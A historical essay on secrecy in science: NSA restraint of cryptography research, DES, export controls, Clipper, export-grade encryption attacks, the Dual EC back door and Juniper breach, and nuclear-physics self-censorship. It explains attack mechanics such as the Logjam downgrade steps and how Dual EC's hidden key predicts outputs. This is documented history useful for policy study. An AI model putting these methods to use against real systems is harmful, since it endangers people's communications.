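Inman broke with the NSA's tradition of silence by giving an interview to *Science* in October 1978 and a public speech three months later. The agency expected open research to do harm. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA couldn't break, or change their existing codes after learning from a published attack that those codes could be read. Academics might also stumble on the principles behind American codes and show other countries how to attack them.

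The last danger was greater because the government used its code machines for decades and couldn't quickly replace them if a published discovery shortened their useful life. Wallerstein reported that some equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030.

Inman said he had shown a congressional intelligence committee documented cases in which publication had caused the country to lose intelligence, but he couldn't describe them in public. Kahn thought the NSA exaggerated how readily countries change their codes. He pointed out that Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite a clear report that the Americans had broken it. He also noted that when two NSA employees defected to the Soviet Union in 1960 and named countries whose codes the agency could read, several of those countries kept using them.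 But he agreed that more cautious governments do change their codes.

In a general study of technical information, submitted to Congress in early 1980, the Commerce Department judged that publication probably did little harm to security, because readers can seldom turn a document into working technology without help from the people who wrote it. Cryptography may be an exception. Davida pointed out that, with a microprocessor, someone could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He was arguing against controls on theory, but his point also gave the NSA more reason to worry about theory.

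Inman told Congress in March 1980 that none of the academics' ideas so far had been new to the government. His staff were more concerned about what the same people might discover in the next ten years. He said that a complete ban on public research would be "a disservice to everyone". In his 1979 speech he proposed limits on a small core of critical information. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts would review its decisions, and anyone who lost money would be compensated.

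The NSA would have liked a law like the one on atomic energy, which makes even a private person's ideas about nuclear weapons secret from the moment they arise. The agency's internal history describes Inman's proposed bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that affected academic freedom. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, recommended fewer restraints on private cryptography and government support for open research. With no prospect of a new law, Inman needed the researchers' consent.

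### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. The NSF funded the group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida.

The NSA's lawyer asked the group to assume that open cryptography could sometimes endanger the country, because he couldn't show them the secret evidence. In May 1980 the members voted 7 to 1 to work out what a system of prior restraint would look like before deciding whether they wanted one. They rejected compulsory review because none of them had sought security clearance, so they couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed, and because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

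Under the scheme they recommended, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and, as far as secrecy allowed, explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to take part, or to do what the NSA asked.

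Only Davida dissented. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases it and the authors reached a solution that satisfied both sides. Two years later, Pierce wrote that the scheme had failed. He said that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, and that the NSA had threatened to enforce restrictive laws instead.

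Pierce took both claims from James Bamford's 1982 book about the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace*, and gave no count of papers. Wallerstein's figures suggest that quite a lot of researchers took part. He put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 papers submitted would be at least 46% of the total if the scheme had been running for one year, and at least 23% if it had been running for two. But he didn't say who had submitted them, and a few cooperative institutions such as MIT might account for a large share.

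Pierce was closer to the truth about the long run. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the review was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that there seemed to have been no lasting chilling effect on academic research. But Banisar (1999), in *Stopping Science*, a critical history of the NSA's policies, wrote that almost no cryptographers without ties to the agency still submitted papers. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review arrangement had broken down after about a decade. It may have formally continued after most researchers had stopped using it.

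The NSA had doubts about the voluntary scheme from the start. It worried most about a "blockbuster", a paper with a breakthrough so large that publishing it would do serious damage. Because authors sent their manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time, such a paper could already be circulating among referees before the agency had read it. The author might also decide not to send it to the agency. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy whom Corrigan-Gibbs interviewed, pointed out that people who make a breakthrough badly want to tell others about it, so they aren't impartial judges. The 44 harmless papers show that reviewers will seldom find anything to object to, but not whether a voluntary scheme would catch a blockbuster.

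### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA had more influence over the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data and that banks also came to use. The National Bureau of Standards had asked the public for designs in 1973 and 1974, and it chose one from IBM with the NSA's advice.

The argument was mostly about the length of the shared secret key, measured in bits (binary digits). An attacker who knows no better method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. According to the NSA's internal history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. That left about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 256 times fewer than with 64 bits and 256 times more than with 48. The National Research Council compared the result with an earlier IBM design that had a 128-bit key, which makes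 the reduction look far greater.

Experts disagreed about whether 56 bits were enough. At a workshop in August 1976, officials said that trying every key with their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most of those who gave estimates thought that a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that most of the scientists it consulted considered the cipher safe for at least five to ten years.

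The committee also found that the NSA had convinced IBM to accept a shorter key but had not tampered with the design. In 1979 Inman called it "totally false" that the agency had intervened to weaken the standard. Corrigan-Gibbs, who has read the internal history, considers that denial misleading at best. Inman later said that the aim had been a cipher strong enough to protect people and companies from their competitors, but not from a country determined to break it. This was a compromise between the agency's two jobs, and the bank customers who would depend on the cipher had no say in it.

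### How long two official secrets lasted

The standard also contained a secret that made it stronger. At a second workshop, in September 1977, outside experts complained that they couldn't fully assess the cipher because IBM wouldn't share all its reasons for the design. IBM answered that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information revealed by the agency's tests. Some critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit.

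IBM was hiding, at least in part, a method called differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the encrypted versions. Differences that appear more often than chance would predict reveal information about the key. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, wrote in 1994 that the IBM team had known of the method by 1974 and had designed the cipher to resist it. He explained that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed a powerful attack on many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the method and published it in 1990, so IBM and the NSA had kept it from academics for about 16 years.

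In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key encryption was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method much like RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, but the ideas reached the open literature much sooner. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea six years after Ellis had it, and the MIT group devised RSA four years after Cocks found his method.

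Neither case shows how long a typical secret lasts, but the British one shows that preventing leaks may not keep knowledge exclusive for long. GCHQ had no known leak, yet it lost its exclusive knowledge within a few years because people elsewhere had started working on the same problem. Differential cryptanalysis may have stayed secret longer partly because few academics were trying to break ciphers in the 1970s.

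### Who gained, and what it cost

The NSA's attempts to restrict new academic work delayed very little of it. The order against Davida lasted eight weeks, and the one on the scrambler lasted less than six months. The agency never managed to limit public-key encryption to governments. Its internal history shows that it regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, even though they had discovered it without access to secrets.

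The techniques then came into use more slowly than the NSA had expected. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that almost nobody outside governments wanted encryption at first, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than he had feared, and the damage to national security was smaller. Outsiders can't check this against the agency's records, but Inman had less reason than most to play down a danger he had spent years warning about.

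Publication therefore broke a state monopoly on knowledge, as the anti-monopoly claim predicts. The new methods ran on ordinary computers, which helped. The NSA still had more influence in 1982 than in 1975. It saw many papers and proposals early, made its first unclassified research grant in the 1982 budget year, and secured a promise from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its cryptography grants with the agency. An executive order of April 1982 also made researchers with government grants responsible for recognising and protecting results that might need classifying. The state did not capture academic research, because researchers could still find other funders and publish without the NSA's approval. The agency came closer to controlling the encryption standard, where it could bargain with one company in private.

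Researchers bore some of the burden, including the students who gave up their own talks and the inventors who couldn't discuss their work with customers. Because differential cryptanalysis was kept secret, other cipher designers also had no warning of it. In 1987 Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL, which Biham and Shamir later broke easily with this technique.

Inman changed his mind, telling Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decisions again, he would be more interested in how quickly researchers could supply codes to protect companies as well as the government. He was thinking of the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter.

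Wallerstein doubted that the voluntary review would work as well in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself and had the expertise to judge the papers, few of which interfered with its mission. In most other sciences, he wrote, the government would find it far harder to judge how a single paper might affect national security. Cryptography soon outgrew these conditions. Inman blamed the review's collapse on the explosion in the number of uses people had found for codes.

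## Encryption products and standards since 1991

In the 1990s the United States government shifted its attention from academic papers on encryption to the products that companies built from this research. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the government had less need to worry about what researchers published if it could keep those products weak or have them built so that officials could read the messages.

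### Export limits and PGP

The State Department controlled encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as if they were weapons until 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard, which some experts had called too short in 1976, has 65,536 times as many.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, ran into these rules after he released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in 1991. PGP was a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt e-mail using RSA, and it soon spread to other countries over the internet. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using PGP, and MIT Press had published its source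 code as a book. The rules allowed printed code to go abroad freely but required a licence for the same code on a disk. Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger were challenging that distinction in court.

Late in 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans to develop "key recovery", which gives someone other than the user a way to obtain the key. Exported products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

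### The Clipper chip

The government had already tried to build this kind of access into hardware. In 1993 it introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted messages with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, later described the design in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The government held a copy of each chip's unique "unit key", an arrangement known as key escrow. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a block of data containing the key for that conversation, encrypted with the unit key. Police with a warrant could record the call, get the unit key from the government, and use it to recover the conversation's key.

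*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described a way around the escrow. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the block contained the right conversation key. It could verify only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. Since there are only 65,536 possible checksums, a computer trying random blocks would eventually find one that the receiving chip accepted. The sender could then use the government's strong cipher while giving the police a useless block.

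Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a prototype card, without needing to know how the secret cipher worked. His method defeated only the government's access and didn't help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper users.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, replied in June 1994 that the design still met its basic objective, and stressed that the chip was voluntary for private users (NIST, 1994). The chip never caught on, and its voluntary status was a problem for the plan even without the flaw Blaze found, because a criminal could buy a different product.

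### Counting foreign products

American companies complained that the export limits were sending their customers to foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers with longer keys than the Data Encryption Standard. The survey also described Brokat, a German company that won half of the European internet-banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers provided. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, helped fund the survey.

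In January 2000 the government lifted most of the limits. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports on exports, and kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern".

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had the most after the United States, with 112, and Algeria, Iraq and Tanzania each had at least one. Products from every region regularly used strong published ciphers such as AES. Publication had given developers in dozens of countries strong encryption they could use on ordinary computers, as both the anti-monopoly claim and the proliferation claim predict.

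That ability was also hard to withdraw. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, but other programmers continued it in at least three versions, which the survey traced to France, Germany and Tanzania.

The fall from 805 foreign products to 546 doesn't mean that encryption became scarcer. Both teams relied on appeals for information and on web searches, and Schneier and colleagues call both totals lower bounds. Very few products appear in both surveys.

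Schneier and colleagues also wrote that the 1999 survey had shown export controls "did nothing" to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. A count of products can't establish that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. It also can't measure use, since a hobbyist's program counts the same as one that millions of people rely on.

A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets, but that export controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their ordinary software. The controls may therefore have kept encryption weak for most people while doing little to stop anyone determined to get stronger encryption. An intelligence agency that collects traffic in bulk could still consider that a success.

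### What the police and intelligence agencies said they lost

The police fear that they won't be able to decipher a suspect's conversations even when a court lets them listen. In the 1990s law-enforcement and national-security officials insisted that strict export controls were essential for fighting international crime and terrorism. Since 2014 American officials have warned that they are "going dark" as more messages are protected by encryption that even the company carrying them can't remove. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear* (2021) reported that in October 2020 the US Justice Department and its British and Australian counterparts issued a joint statement saying that encryption posed "significant challenges to public safety" and urging companies to find "reasonable, technically feasible solutions".

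Schneier and colleagues reply that capable criminals would switch to a foreign product if American ones had back doors. They concede that the police would catch people too careless or lazy to switch, but expect that other mistakes would get these people caught anyway. This is a guess, and the survey contains no evidence on how often criminals change their software. A detective could reasonably reply that many of the criminals police investigate are careless.

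Intelligence agencies' losses are harder to judge, because the agencies can't disclose which traffic they can no longer read. They also have methods other than breaking encryption. According to a 2011 document leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, Britain's GCHQ had developed secret ways into at least 13 models of one brand of firewall, with the NSA's knowledge.

A National Research Council committee weighed these losses in 1996. Its members included lawyers, computer scientists and people from the intelligence world. They concluded that wide use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. They wanted the government to relax export controls gradually but not abolish them.

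### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The export limits kept weakening internet security long after the government relaxed them. In the 1990s, engineers added "export-grade" options to the protocols that protect web connections. For public-key methods, these options used numbers of at most 512 bits. An attacker can use mathematical shortcuts on such numbers instead of trying every value, so the gap in strength between them and a 40-bit key is smaller than their lengths suggest. Many servers kept the options so that old software would still work.

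Researchers published two attacks on this leftover export-grade encryption in 2015. In the FREAK attack, someone who controls the network between a browser and a server asks the server for an export-grade RSA key, and a faulty browser accepts the short key it never requested. By then anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key in three to four hours on rented computers for $75, according to slides from UC San Diego.

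The Logjam attack used a flaw in the protocol itself, so it also worked against browsers without FREAK's programming error. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described it. The attack is on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which a browser and a server agree on a secret key over an open line, and it has four steps:

1. The browser sends the server a list of the encryption methods it can use. The attacker replaces the list with a request for the export-grade version of Diffie–Hellman.
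2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime number and signs its reply. The signature covers the number but not the name of the method.
3. The attacker changes the name back to ordinary Diffie–Hellman and passes the reply on. The browser finds a valid signature and accepts the short number.
4. The attacker calculates the secret key, and can then read or change everything that passes between the two.

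The calculation in the last step would normally take too long. But most of the work depends only on the prime number, and 92% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of the same two primes. The researchers spent a week preparing for each prime, and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

Researchers scanned the internet in March 2015, 15 years after the US government relaxed its limits on encryption exports. Of 539,000 popular sites with encrypted connections, 8.4%, or about 45,000, still accepted the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The share was smaller among all servers with certificates that browsers trust, though the paper gives it as 3.4% in one place and 4.9% in another. These figures measure exposure, not how many people criminals or spies actually attacked. The main browser makers responded by rejecting key exchanges that used short primes.

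The limits were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but anyone who connected to one of these servers was at risk, including Americans. The UC San Diego slides also give a European example. Designers in France produced a mobile-phone cipher called GEA-1 in 1998, under instructions to make it exportable. In 2021, researchers found an attack on it that needs only about as many steps as trying every 40-bit key.

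Adrian and colleagues also estimated that a state could afford the same kind of preparation for a 1,024-bit prime, and that preparing for just one would let it eavesdrop on 18% of popular encrypted sites. Leaked documents about the NSA's attacks on private networks were consistent with the agency having this ability, but didn't prove it.

### How a random-number standard could hide a back door

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers need random numbers. A program called a generator turns a small amount of real randomness, which it keeps as a secret internal number, into a long series of outputs. Anyone who learns the internal number can calculate all the later outputs and the keys made from them.

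In June 2006 NIST approved a standard with four random number generators. The NSA had supplied two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). Dual EC uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Such points can be multiplied by whole numbers, but no one knows a practical way to undo the multiplication. In each round the generator multiplies *Q* by its secret number *s* and outputs most of the result. It then multiplies *P* by *s* to get its next secret number.

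Now suppose the designer chose a number *d* in private and made *P* equal to *dQ*. The designer can take an output, *sQ*, and multiply it by *d*:

*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

The result is the generator's next secret number. With ordinary numbers, if *Q* is 5 and *d* is 3, then *P* is 15. If *s* is 7, the output is 35, and 3 × 35 gives 105, which is also 7 × 15. Anyone could find *s* here by dividing 35 by 5, but on the curve only someone who knows *d* can get from the output to the next secret number. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, which leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try. An eavesdropper can often see an output because common protocols send some random numbers unencrypted.

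Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this in a short conference talk in August 2007. They showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a *d*. They couldn't show that the NSA had, because nobody can practically calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*.

### Why Dual EC survived until 2013

A few people involved in the standard had known of the danger for years. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen reconstruct the story from e-mails and patent files in *Dual EC* (2015). In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project where *Q* came from. The colleague answered that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating it more openly and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly.

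By January 2005, two researchers at Certicom, a Canadian company, had discovered the back door and described it in a patent application. The US Patent Office sent the application to the Defense Department, which recommended against a secrecy order. The full explanation became public in July 2006, a month after NIST approved the standard, but most cryptographers overlooked it until December 2013.

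NIST could have replaced the points with new ones, generated so that anyone could verify that nobody had a *d*. It allowed users to generate their own points, but advised them not to and refused to certify products that used them. Government contractors often needed that certification. Kelsey recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the danger hadn't seemed like a real threat. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), he explained that NIST had relied on the NSA's expertise in elliptic curves because it lacked its own.

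After the 2007 talk, Bruce Schneier publicly advised people never to use Dual EC. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard. Most cryptographers thought the matter was over, since Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its outputs weren't quite random. But RSA Security had made it the default in BSAFE, encryption software that other companies built into their products. Matthew Green wrote in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that RSA Security hadn't really hidden this, but that it was such an odd choice that no one in the field had known. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do it, which Green says the company "sort of denies".

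To test how much damage the back door could do, Bernstein and other researchers put their own points, for which they knew *d*, into several products. With 16 processors, they broke a connection protected by one version of BSAFE in less than three seconds, and one protected by another version in about an hour.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Snowden. *The New York Times* wrote that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 standard. That month NIST told everyone to stop using Dual EC, and it removed Dual EC from the standard in June 2015.

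Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a different account in 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose one so slow, and had been happy for others to use their own points. He also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in real life. Bernstein and colleagues point out that his account doesn't explain the ban on certifying other points or the reported payment. They also met his challenge by testing the attack.

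Researchers had published the danger within about a year of the standard's approval, but it remained for six more years. They could prove that a back door was possible, but NIST wanted evidence that someone had the key, and only the NSA could have supplied that evidence. A leak eventually ended the deadlock, but publication still helped outsiders uncover the abuse, because it made the leak much easier to act on. *The New York Times* didn't name Dual EC, but it identified the weakness as the one two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007, so other experts knew at once what the documents meant.

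Publication would probably have worked faster if critics had known which products used Dual EC, or if NIST had had the expertise to overrule the NSA. NIST has since promised to name any NSA co-authors on its standards, publish a reply to every public comment, and hire more cryptographers. Kelsey thought procedural changes were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual EC, and put more hope in independent expertise and a different relationship with the NSA.

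### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. CyberScoop reported that Juniper told congressional investigators it had done so "at the request of a customer". According to Bloomberg, a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the customer was the Defense Department, which made Dual EC a condition of some contracts. The department declined to discuss it.

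After the Snowden reports, Juniper assured its customers that they were safe because it used its own *Q* and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues analyzed dozens of versions of the firewall's software and found that the second generator never ran. A programming error caused the software to skip the loop that should have started it, so the firewall sent out Dual EC's raw output. Juniper had also lengthened some of the random numbers that the firewall sent unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 bytes an attacker needs to exploit Dual EC.

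In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its *Q* with another. Juniper unknowingly distributed the altered software for three years. The intruders had presumably kept the matching *d*, which would have let them decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls. Bloomberg's sources blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, and China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling". No victims had come forward by 2021.

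The NSA calls a weakness that it alone can exploit "NOBUS", for "nobody but us". Nobody outside Juniper knows whether anyone held the key to the company's original *Q*, but the intruders needed to change only a few numbers to replace it with a *Q* of their own. Customers couldn't have detected the change by testing the output, which looked just as random as before.

Juniper found the altered code in December 2015 and released a repair with little explanation. Outside researchers examined the software and worked out within days what the intruders had done. Juniper's repair had restored the old *Q* but left the Dual EC generator in place. The company agreed to remove the generator only after the press covered the researchers' results.

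## Nuclear physics and virus research

The case for withholding results is stronger in nuclear physics and virus research than in cryptography. When someone breaks a code, its users can switch to another, but people have no such remedy against an atomic bomb, and a vaccine against a new virus takes months to make and distribute. Some nuclear physicists and virus researchers tried to restrain themselves before governments made rules for them.

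### Szilard's attempt at silence in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worked out in 1933 how a chain reaction might release the energy in atoms. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, would hit a nucleus and release two more, which would then hit other nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on letters and interviews, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patent.

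In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that neutrons could split uranium. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus released new neutrons, which a bomb would require. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep such work secret.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling him that nothing should be published if uranium turned out to release neutrons. According to Weart, the letter was more tentative, and Szilard promised only to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published a report that uranium releases neutrons.

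Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to withhold the Columbia results. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing.

At the end of March the group cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists and several American laboratories agreed. Niels Bohr joined too, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

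Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and expected nuclear power stations long before bombs. He also feared that his team would lose the credit, and then the funding, if it kept quiet. The French doubted that everyone would keep to the plan, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An American news release had wrongly suggested that scientists in Washington had already announced the crucial result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, attributed the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but the French cable that Weart quotes mentions the news release.

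On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each split released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and three German scientists alerted theirs in two letters. One team had undone an agreement that nearly everyone else had accepted, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. It is hard to say how long the agreement would otherwise have lasted. Only the teams in Paris and New York were doing this experiment, but they had reached the same result within weeks of each other, and German physicists might have followed.

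### Self-censorship from 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, the splitting of nuclei. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted the government to set up a committee on uranium, but it left censorship to the physicists. Szilard therefore started with his own work, withholding a paper in February 1940 that showed a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also realised that withholding papers harmed unknown young physicists more than famous ones, and suggested paying them extra to compensate.

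That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how carbon affects neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and they found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists then made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it.

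Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Other historians put more weight on how few resources Germany gave the work. Keeping the figure secret also misled allies, since British and French scientists in England thought carbon an unlikely choice too.

In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process, and scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

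Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee approved the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date. The censorship was complete within weeks, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, and the government played no part in it.

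Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Breit also had an official position, needed agreement within only one country, and could rely on John Tate, the editor who handled nearly every important American physics paper. The promise to authors was mostly kept. According to APS News (2024), Tate's journal received an army statement in April 1946 urging the release of wartime research that no longer endangered security. Turner's paper appeared that year.

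### What the silence gave away

Readers of the journals could see that papers were missing. In the early 1940s TIME reported that atom research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from some foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

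Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and the *Physical Review* had published a report of it. The lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans had a secret project, according to a Soviet account repeated second-hand by Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science.

Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet spies were reporting on the British and American projects shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, after scientists and spies had urged him to. In 1944 Kurchatov, its scientific director, was still complaining to the head of the secret police that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory".

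Soviet physicists had also thought of the bomb independently. The University of Maryland has a letter in which two physicists at an institute in Ukraine described one and proposed that the government build it in secret. Officials found their evidence inconclusive, but changed their minds after the American explosions of 1945 and awarded the two men certificates for their invention. The United States could hide its methods for longer, but using the bomb showed every government that one could work.

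### The Smyth Report and the Atomic Energy Act

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of the bomb project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Smyth explained the basic physics and the main ways of producing the material for a bomb, but left out most of the engineering and the design of the plutonium weapon. The army wanted to make clear what its scientists could and couldn't discuss. Smyth argued that citizens needed information to make wise decisions about policy.

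The Soviet government had the Smyth Report translated, and its scientists could see which methods had worked. Spies gave them much more, and Stalin had known about the American project for years before most Americans heard of it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two.

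The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 extended secrecy into peacetime. It restricted all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Unlike most government secrets, which an official has to classify, this information was secret as soon as someone thought of it, even if that person worked alone and had never seen a government document. It stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that it was safe to publish. The government tried to enforce this rule against a magazine in the *Progressive* case of 1979.

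The Commission had far more power over its field than the NSA had over cryptography. It owned the country's bomb material and the plants that made it, and until 1954 no private company could own a reactor. It also controlled the evidence that outsiders needed to challenge it. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s, so the public couldn't weigh their reasons while the decision was open.

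People who thought the Commission had harmed them faced the same problem. Ranchers in Utah sued after thousands of their sheep died following bomb tests in Nevada in 1953. They lost the case in 1956, after government experts denied that radiation was to blame. In 1982 the same judge found that officials had withheld evidence and deceived his court, but an appeal court overturned that finding.

The Act also stopped the United States from sharing nuclear research with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain repeated much of the work and tested its own weapon in 1952.

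### Scarce material and the spread of the bomb

A country needed more than secret knowledge to build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the bomb, about 84% of it on the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium and about 4% on Los Alamos. Another country would have to build similar plants, however much it knew.

The Soviet programme shows how much access to uranium mattered. Its scientists had Fuchs's description in 1945 but were very short of uranium. That year Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, recalled Kurchatov saying that this had saved them about a year, which is close to the lower estimate of the time they gained from espionage.

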